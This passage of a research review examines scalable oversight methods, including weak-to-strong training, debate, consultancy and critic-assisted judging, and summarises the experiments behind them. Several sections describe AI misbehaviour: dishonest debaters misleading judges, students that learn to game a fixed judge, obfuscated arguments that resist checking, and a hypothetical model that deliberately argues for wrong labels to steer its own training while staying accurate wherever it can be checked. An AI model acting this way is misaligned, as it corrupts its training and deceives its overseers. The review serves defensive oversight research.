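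In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how different kinds of label errors affect the student, first with simple linear classifiers. The supervisor could use only some of a GPT-4-family model's internal features for the SciQ questions, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any prediction the supervisor made, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the errors were instead random flips of correct labels, at the same overall accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random flips to a limited supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

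They then finetuned language models on several equally accurate sets of labels. In one set the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, in another on the shortest, and in others on items the strong ceiling model found especially hard or easy. The students' results varied widely. Students learned errors tied to question length much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

In the most extreme test, a sentence at the end of each question stated the weak supervisor's label, so the student could match the label by copying it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% on the original tasks to 4.6%.

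How long the student trains also matters. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell within a single pass through the data as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on the ChatGPT preference data, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument against excessive training on weak labels.

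### Misfit: what the student fails to copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this idea precise for tasks in which models predict numbers and the loss is the squared difference. They define *misfit* as the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and prove that

$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

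If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1, because the student avoids the error it fails to copy.

The proof is geometric. It assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels. If the truth is also in the set, the line from the labels to the student and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

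Disagreement isn't good in itself. If the truth lies outside the set, a student may disagree with its labels because it can't learn the task. Charikar and colleagues add error terms for a student that can only approximate the truth and for a limited training sample. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the usual classification loss, with a further error term if the set isn't convex.

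Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among several weak supervisors by picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. This rule produced the best student on two of three datasets of molecular properties. Choosing the largest weak model would have produced the same student in those two cases and a slightly better one in the third, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the rule.

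### The errors a student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for the student's error that also covers tasks the student can't learn perfectly. It uses the following symbols:

- $f$ is the true function, which gives the correct value for every item.
- $e$ is the supervisor's error, so its labels are $f+e$.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square over all items, so $\|e\|^2$ is the supervisor's mean squared error.
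- $P$ extracts the part of a function that the student can represent, and $Q$ extracts the rest, so $e = Pe + Qe$.
- $A = \|Qf\|^2$ is the floor, the error that would remain if the student trained on correct labels.
- $R_S$ is the student's risk, which is its mean squared error against the truth.

A student that fits its labels as closely as it can learns $Pf + Pe$. Its distance from the truth then has two parts at right angles to each other, the part of the truth it can't represent and the part of the error it can, so

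$$R_S = A + \|Pe\|^2 \qquad\text{while}\qquad \|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

The student inherits all of $Pe$ and filters out $Qe$. It outperforms its supervisor only if $Qe$ is larger than the floor.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two imaginary worlds that differ only in the kind of error the supervisors make. In both worlds, the floor is 2 and the two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2, for an average of 5.

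| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisor's error | Student's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First world, supervisor 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| First world, supervisor 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First world, average | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second world, supervisor 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Second world, supervisor 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second world, average | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

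On average, students beat their supervisors by 2 in the first world and do worse than them by 1 in the second. In the first world, the supervisor with four times the error produces the better student.

By the same arithmetic, assistance could improve the labels and harm the student. Suppose a supervisor's labels contain 1 unit of error that the student can represent and would learn, and 4 units that it can't represent and would ignore. With a floor of 2, the student's risk is 3. If reading debates removes 3 units of the error the student would ignore but adds 1 unit of the error it would learn, the total label error falls from 5 to 3, but the student's risk rises from 3 to 4.

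If we know only that the supervisor's error is 5 and the floor is 2, the student's risk could be anywhere from 2 to 7. Li and Cai prove that knowing how several supervisors' errors overlap doesn't narrow this range either, provided the space of possible errors is large enough. Weighting supervisors by their own accuracy can therefore give almost no weight to a supervisor the student should have relied on, because the student would have filtered out that supervisor's large error. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured.

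*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division in linear regression. The student inherits the teacher's errors one for one along the directions it has learned and suppresses the teacher's noise in other directions.

### How far this applies to language models

Li and Cai's formula assumes squared loss and a linear learner. When a linear learner is trained on a blend of two label sets, its predictions are the same blend of the predictions it would make after training on each set separately. A linear classifier fitted with squared loss on a model's frozen features meets this condition, but ordinary finetuning doesn't, because it also changes the features. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data.

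Even among linear learners, the simple formula holds only for those that fit their labels as closely as they can. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label, as heavy regularization might. If the true value is 1, this learner predicts 0.5 when trained on correct labels and 1 when trained on labels of 2. The formula needs an extra term to account for the label's error and the learner's error canceling out.

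Finetuned language models are harder to analyze because there is no fixed boundary on what the student can represent. A large model could probably fit almost any pattern of errors if it trained for long enough. In practice, what it copies depends on how easy each pattern is to learn from the available data before training stops. This fits the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw, but it means nobody can calculate $Pe$ for such a student in advance. Larger students in their experiments also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although a larger model can represent more functions. The theory helps explain why more accurate labels aren't always more valuable, but it doesn't predict how large the difference between accuracy and value will be.

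### Signs of the effect in experiments

Sang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they combined weak supervisors without debates. They trained GPT-2 models on SciQ and combined them in two standard ways. *Bagging* averages several versions of a model, and *boosting* trains models in sequence, each concentrating on items the earlier ones got wrong. They tried two kinds of bagging, one that trained each copy on a different random sample of the data and one that combined classifiers reading 13 different layers of the same model.

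| Weak supervisor | Label accuracy (%) | GPT-2 Large student (%) | GPT-2 XL student (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 69.4 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 copies, different samples | 71.4 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| 13 layers combined | 71.9 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 66.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 copies, different samples | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

Combining layers produced the most accurate labels, but both students did better with labels from the copies. Sang and colleagues suggest that this is because the copies were more diverse. That would fit the theory, since classifiers built on the same model probably share many of its systematic errors, and averaging can't remove an error they all make.

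The difference between the two kinds of bagging is too small to prove much. The students' scores differ by 0.6 and 0.7 points, or about 13 of the 2,000 test items, and each score has a standard error of about one point. GPT-2 Small alone scored 66.1% as a supervisor in the bagging experiment and 68.5% in the boosting experiment, so results vary considerably between runs. The last row is perhaps more informative, because labels that were 2.8 points more accurate made no difference to the XL student. Boosting gave similar results. Its better version raised label accuracy by 1.0 point, while the Large student gained 0.8 points and the XL student lost 0.6.

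Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide broader evidence. They measure how similar two models are by how often they agree, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

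Goel and colleagues paired four weak models with three strong ones and ran weak-to-strong training on 15 tasks. The more similar the supervisor was to the untrained student, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. With that difference held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant, and similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

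Goel and colleagues also checked how often students copied avoidable errors. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling model was right, the students were right on 71.9% of items and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right on 42.2% of items. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some of it could be ordinary variation, since two training runs of the same model also get different items wrong.

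The supervisor's own knowledge could help the student a good deal. The ceiling model averaged 86.3%, and a student that got right everything that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right would have reached 89.2%.

### When the student's own base model gives the help

In both debate pipelines described earlier, the assistant and the student started from the same base model. This may introduce the kind of label errors that the student learns most easily.

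Suppose the base model has a misconception about chemistry. Even without any intent to deceive, it will probably write a fluent case for the wrong answer and a weak case for the right one. If the supervisor accepts the wrong answer, the mistake enters the labels, and the student learns it easily because it starts with the same misconception. Without the debate, the supervisor might have labelled that item correctly. It would have made other mistakes, but the student could have filtered out some of them because it didn't share them.

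A student may copy more errors from labels that its own base model helped to produce. This is an inference from theory and from experiments with unassisted supervisors. No one seems to have measured it, but two papers make it plausible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble the judges' own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The supervisor in both debate pipelines was also a Qwen model.

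*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep et al., 2025) analyzes the nearest theoretical case, in which the strong base model uses the weak labels to generate new ones. Under the paper's assumptions, some error remains however much data there is, because the base model's prior still influences the new labels. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves some error. The parallel with debate is loose, since the weak supervisor still makes the final decision in a debate pipeline.

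The danger may be limited. A label that repeats a mistake the student would have made anyway misses a chance to correct it, but may not make the student worse. Help from the base model can also remove more inherited errors than it adds, as Sang and colleagues' background facts apparently did.

The greater risk may be that the supervisor loses knowledge that only it has. *Confirmation Bias* reanalyses earlier oversight experiments and concludes that their good results were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things the models didn't. If an assistant persuades a supervisor to disregard such knowledge, the labels move closer to what the student already believes and teach it less. The effect on the student's accuracy depends on how often the supervisor was right when it disagreed with the student.

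A direct test would train two copies of the same student on labels from the same supervisor. The supervisor would make one set of labels with help from the student's base model and the other with help from an equally able model from a different family. Before training, the experimenter would randomly correct labels in the less accurate set until both sets were equally accurate. If the inference is right, the student trained on labels made with its own base model's help should do worse.

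### What to measure, and what a few correct labels can settle

A study of assisted labels should report both label accuracy and how often the trained student repeats the supervisor's mistakes, with and without the help. It is also useful to measure how much the mistakes in the labels overlap with those of the untrained student. If assistance makes the labels more accurate but also increases this overlap, the student may gain less than expected from the accuracy alone. Researchers can also check whether errors cluster in a subject or a type of question, since a student is more likely to learn clustered errors.

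These checks need correct labels, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't replace them. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors give identical labels and the students make identical predictions, but the correct labels differ. The first supervisor's student is better than its supervisor in one world and worse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which world is real. Agreement among supervisors doesn't help either, because they may all agree after reading the same bad argument.

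A small set of correct labels can settle a more limited question, which is how best to combine the available label sets. In Li and Cai's model, with plentiful unlabelled data, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of label sets, $n$ is the number of correct labels, and $v^2$ is a bound on the mean square of the correct labels, which is 1 if we code Yes and No as 1 and −1. When we combine assisted and unassisted labels, $m$ is 2, so 200 correct labels keep the loss in mean squared error below about 0.005, whatever the size of the student.

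For language models, the practical equivalent is to train one student on each set of labels and compare them on items with known answers. If the two students disagree on 10% of items and one is 5 points more accurate, about 160 items are enough to put the difference two standard errors from zero. If they disagree on 5% and the difference is 1 point, it takes about 2,000. A small set is therefore enough to detect a large benefit or a serious failure, but not gains as small as most of those in Lang and colleagues' debate experiment.

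The correct labels must also cover the items that matter. Li and Cai show that a random sample may miss rare kinds of item, and that the resulting loss can be large even when the supervisors' average errors look the same. If people can correctly label only easy questions, the sample gives no direct evidence about which errors the student inherits on hard ones.

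## How do persuasive but wrong arguments get into the labels?

A debate or critique can also talk a supervisor out of a correct label. This can happen while the supervisor is labelling a fixed set of items, before any model has trained to win its approval. A wrong argument may reach the supervisor for any of these reasons:

- The assistant is honest but mistaken.
- The experimenter has told the assistant to defend the wrong answer.
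- The argument is too long or intricate for the supervisor to check.
- The assistant wants the label to be wrong.

The usual safeguard is an opposing debater, which works better against some of these than others.

### From one argument to the student

Suppose a question asks what causes the seasons, and the proposed answer is Earth's changing distance from the Sun. Without help, the supervisor correctly labels this No. The assistant then points out that Earth's orbit isn't a perfect circle, so its distance from the Sun varies over the year. That is true, but it doesn't explain the seasons, since Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. The supervisor finds the argument convincing and changes the label to Yes. The student trains on the question, the answer and the Yes label, but not on the argument.

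One bad label would do little harm, but an assistant with a misconception about the seasons will probably repeat it on related questions. Suppose 80 of 1,000 items are about the seasons and the unassisted supervisor mislabels 20% of all items at random.

| | Items | Wrong labels without help | Wrong labels with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasons | 80 | 16 | 76 |
| Everything else | 920 | 184 | 64 |
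| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 140 |

The help corrects 120 labels and makes 60 correct ones wrong, so label accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. A student that learns the majority label for each kind of item would get nearly everything right if trained on the unassisted labels, but would score only about 92% if trained on the assisted ones, because it would get every question about the seasons wrong. A real student with limited data would also benefit from having fewer scattered errors in its labels, so the drop in its accuracy would be smaller or might disappear.

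If $w$ is the share of unassisted labels that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that help corrects, and $k$ the share of correct labels that it corrupts, then

$$\text{change in label accuracy} = wc - (1-w)k$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.2, $c$ is 0.6 and $k$ is 0.075. Corrupted labels matter more when the supervisor is already accurate. If it is right 90% of the time, help improves label accuracy only if it corrects wrong labels at more than nine times the rate at which it corrupts correct ones.

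### Honest mistakes

An assistant can corrupt a label without a good argument, by confidently suggesting a wrong answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gave models school mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint. The hint lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, from 99.4%, and GPT-3.5's by 8.8 points. The models often worked out the correct answer in their reasoning and then replaced it with the one in the hint. Under pressure, models gave up correct answers 30.1% of the time on questions about cause and effect, compared with 2.1% in mathematics.

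A debate may not catch an honest mistake, because two debaters can disagree and both be wrong. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges did at least as well when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. The researchers conclude that judges tend to endorse plausible arguments when both sides are wrong, and that debate transcripts make this worse. The large gains described earlier came from a different format, in which a critic could agree or disagree with a single answer.

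The risk is greatest when the judge has no other source of information. In Adhikari and Lapata's setup, the judge can't see the image, and they warn that an eloquent model can lead it to a false conclusion by describing things that aren't there. Keeping only the labels the judge is confident about may not remove all the corrupted ones. Recchia and colleagues found that people grew more confident in a system's answers even when the answers were wrong.

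### Advocates for the wrong side

When an experimenter assigns the sides, the judge hears an argument for the wrong answer in half of all consultancies and in every debate. Two studies tested whether judges can still reach the right answer, and whether this gets harder as the advocates become more persuasive.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same dataset but had language models do all the arguing. Judges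 chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with consultancy (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80 | 78 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 78 | 88 |

When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant, but with human advocates, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%)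 than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies were easy to spot, while judges never fully trusted an honest consultant.

Khan and colleagues tested the trend more thoroughly, with many debaters of varying skill. They measured a model's persuasiveness by how often it convinced the judge, whether or not its answer was correct. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, which left them more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

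In consultancy, the judge becomes less accurate as consultants get better at arguing for wrong answers. Suppose consultants argue for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 95% of arguments for right answers and 80% of those for wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is the average of 95% and 20%, or 57.5%. If more skilful consultants raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 90%, accuracy falls to 52.5%. If the judge accepts every argument, accuracy is 50%.

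The model judge in Khan and colleagues' study was already close to that limit. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, so its poor score under consultancy partly reflects how easily it was persuaded. He and two colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for a follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). They found that judges were more accurate with debaters trained to win, but found no such relationship for consultants. The evidence that skilled debaters improve judges' accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that skilled consultants reduce it, at least on reading comprehension.

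A consultant can talk people out of correct beliefs even on a familiar topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. In 140 cases, someone who started with the right answer heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, and only 49.3% still had the right answer afterwards. In the notation above, $k$ was about 0.51. Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and it helped people with mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19 about equally.

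The reading experiments gave honest debaters an advantage, because they could prove what the story said by quoting it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Many questions that people would want a strong model to answer have no trusted text to quote. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so the results may not apply to a deceptive model.

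### How the judge changes the result

A judge can miss the honest debater's case even when it is the better one. Michael and colleagues reviewed the about 25 debates that human judges got wrong. The most common problem, in 46% of them, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge already had, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. A debate could have more than one of these problems.

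Better judges can avoid some of these mistakes. The two best judges in the study judged a combined 36 debates and were right in all of them. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates, and the strongest, GPT-4-Turbo, was the most accurate with every debater. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates made some models more accurate and others less. A study with one judge therefore can't show whether a kind of help works in general.

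The choice of judge also matters when one model evaluates how another responds to criticism. Chang and Geng used two judges to assess the same responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o rated Claude as accepting good critiques and resisting bad ones, but GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, rated it as often giving in to bad ones. An authoritative tone from the critic also made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers 14.8% more often than a polite tone did, with no gain in accuracy.

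Using several judges doesn't necessarily keep persuasive but wrong arguments out of the labels. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct answer more often than they adopted one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different kinds of judges, which suggests that the judges on a panel need to differ from each other.

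### Arguments too long to check

An honest opponent can correct a judge only if it can find the error and explain it, which it may not be able to do when an argument has very many steps. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated-arguments problem* in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge that checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The opponent is supposed to point out the error, but it may know only that the conclusion is false, in which case it can say only that there is probably a flaw somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have no good way to tell the difference. The judge will then either accept false conclusions or reject true ones, depending on whether it trusts long arguments.

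*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes that the judge should leave a debate undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case. In a labelling pipeline, the supervisor would leave such items unlabelled. This keeps out some bad labels, but it also discards correct answers that need a long argument, so the student gets fewer labels for the questions where a strong model might be most useful.

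Almost all of the experiments described so far used free-form debate, in which the two sides write prose. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The debates in the labelling experiments were short (Khan and colleagues, for example, capped theirs at 900 words), so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

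Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a more structured format in 2025, called *prover–estimator debate*. It works as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

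The estimator gains by giving accurate probabilities, and the prover gains by exposing inaccurate ones, so the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still give the conclusion only a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$), so the prover can't win just by hiding one error among many steps.

But an estimator could use the same arithmetic to cast doubt on a sound argument. It would be wrong by only one percentage point on each step, so the prover would gain very little by challenging any of them. So the theory guarantees an advantage for honesty only when the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. It also assumes that both players respond to each other almost as well as possible. A long argument that fails if any one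 step fails is usually unstable, so the guarantee doesn't cover every honest argument.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. They used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from the reading dataset that Khan and colleagues used, with larger commercial models as the trusted judge. They trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and they trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

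Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one round to the next. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better after four days of training.

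Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in models trained this way. They attribute the failure to the structure of the training as well as the size of the models, but the evidence for that is thin. The prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show what the incentives would teach a prover that learns. The small models also couldn't break down a claim coherently, which makes them a poor test of the theory. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. They acknowledge that the results don't refute the theory. The experiment does show that nobody can yet take the theory's assumptions for granted in practice, and the reply to obfuscated arguments remains theoretical until someone trains capable models to play the game.

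### An assistant with a stake in the labels

When the assistant is a copy of the future student, its arguments affect what the student learns. A model with a preference about how training should change it would have a reason to argue for some labels whether or not they were correct. Nobody has reported this in the debate pipelines, and the small models in them probably had no such preferences. But a strong model that can't be trusted could use its arguments to influence its own training.

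If a model deliberately argued for wrong labels, this would be harder to detect than an honest mistake. A misconception about the seasons, for example, also causes errors on easy questions, where the supervisor might notice them. A model arguing for wrong labels on purpose would have a reason to be accurate wherever the supervisor could check.

Ordinary training can produce a similar pattern. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used weak models to train stronger ones to prefer harmless responses, while a second objective, such as helpfulness, conflicted with that goal. They then looked at the items that the strong model got right when trained for harmlessness alone but wrong when the second objective was added. In almost all of their experiments, some of these errors were on items within the strong model's knowledge but outside the weak supervisor's. They call this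 *weak-to-strong deception* and measure it by the share of the errors that fall on such items.

This share rose as the capability gap between the two models grew. It fell somewhat when the weak model first trained an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one.

The measure can't establish "deception" in the usual sense, because it doesn't require the student to know what its supervisor can check. A model counts as knowing an item if its confidence in the right answer is above 75% after training on correct labels. The trend could also arise without deception. A stronger student knows more items that its supervisor doesn't, so a larger share of the losses would fall on those items even if they occurred at random. The finding still matters because a weak supervisor can't see these losses, whatever causes them. If the supervisor tested the student only on items the supervisor understood,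 the student would look better behaved than it was.

### When an opponent exposes the lie

The standard reply to this problem is that a liar in a debate faces an equally capable opponent. When someone at Michael's talk asked whether rewarding good debaters would make models manipulative, he answered that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. He added that judges could reject arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules.

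Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. The human debates in Michael and colleagues' study also provide some evidence that debate helps judges reject wrong answers, since judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

A rebuttal works only if the opponent knows the claim is false, can show why, and has a judge who follows the explanation. Shared misconceptions, obfuscated arguments and inattentive judges each remove one of these conditions. The opponent must also try to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that its simple form of debate assumes the two sides really oppose each other. That assumption fails if two copies of a model are both trying to get the same wrong label accepted.

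The debaters in the labelling pipelines get no reward for winning, so their only reason to oppose each other is the prompt's instruction. Training them with opposed rewards would give them a stronger reason. An opponent from a different developer would also have less of a stake in what the student learns, although it might still make the same unintentional mistakes.

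## Does the help survive when the student is optimised against the assisted judge?

In the labelling experiments, the supervisor finishes labelling before the student starts training. When the student is trained on rewards instead, it writes a batch of answers, the judge rules on them, and training makes the approved kind of answer more likely in the next batch. A judge that errs on one answer in a hundred does little harm to a fixed set of labels, but a student rewarded by that judge can learn to write more of the answers that the judge wrongly approves. This is called judge hacking, and it raises the judge's approval rate without making the answers more correct.

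*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) argues that training reinforces a pattern only if the student happens to produce it and the judge then rewards it. Hard questions are especially risky under GRPO, the method used in the critique experiments, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If the judge accepts seven of eight answers to an easy question, each accepted answer is 0.4 standard deviations above the average. If it accepts one of eight answers to a hard question, that answer is 2.6 standard deviations above. When the student can't solve the hard question, the one accepted answer is probably wrong, yet training reinforces it much more strongly than a correct answer to the easy question.

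Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small Qwen2.5 students against fixed judges on school mathematics problems. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance of the smaller student's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. None of the 12 pairings of student and judge gained more than 4 points of accuracy at any checkpoint. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger student's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that student had not improved more. The smaller student didn't detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers.

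Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the student. Wang found that the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter more than its lead over the student. A 0.5B student fooled a 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5B student fooled a 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead. Wang's twelve pairings are too few to settle this, and only one had a judge smaller than its student. If the judge's own ability does matter most, assistance looks more promising, because a useful critique improves that ability.

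### The first attempts to train debaters

The earliest training experiments tested whether judges stay accurate as debaters learn to win. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used reinforcement learning to train models based on Claude 2 to defend assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also being trained on correct answers, and stronger debaters had no clear separate effect on its accuracy.

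Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama debater against a fixed judge. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more convincing, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

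The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. Debaters' success with the training judge correlated strongly with their success with an untrained GPT-4o judge (0.98), while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. However, refutation had little to do with debate's success. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. An opponent may help mainly by giving the judge something to compare with a bad argument, so that bad arguments are rewarded less during training.

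Both experiments assigned each debater a side and hid the text from the judge, so the debaters learned to argue better for answers they hadn't chosen. Neither experiment could show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A student that is also its own critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. The student was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never changed. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. Each round worked as follows:

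1. The student, as proposer, writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The two players split the reward according to the votes. If six of the eight favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
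5. Both sets of rewards update the one shared model.

Both players can reason privately at any length, but the judge sees only their visible text. The baseline removes the critic. A third version rewards correct final answers directly and serves as the strong ceiling. In the other two versions, the experimenters use the correct answers only for scoring.

The judge got 66.7% of the validation set right when it solved the problems itself. The student started slightly below that score and soon passed it. After training, a user would see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic doesn't have to be honest or pleasant. In a companion post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt.

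### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

A judge's raw accuracy can hide hacking if most answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely yes-or-no verdicts follow the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{b-ca}{\sqrt{c(1-c)\,a(1-a)}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $a$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share that are both correct and accepted. Perfect verdicts score 1. If the verdicts were unrelated to the truth, $b$ would equal $ca$ and the score would be 0.

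Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.47. If it later accepts all 75 correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, it is still right 76% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.17.

Kenton and colleagues count any fall in MCC during training as reward hacking. That is slightly too broad, because MCC could also fall if the student stopped making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remained. But that explanation doesn't fit the baseline, where the student's accuracy fell as its reward rose.

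### Two points of accuracy and a longer-lasting judge

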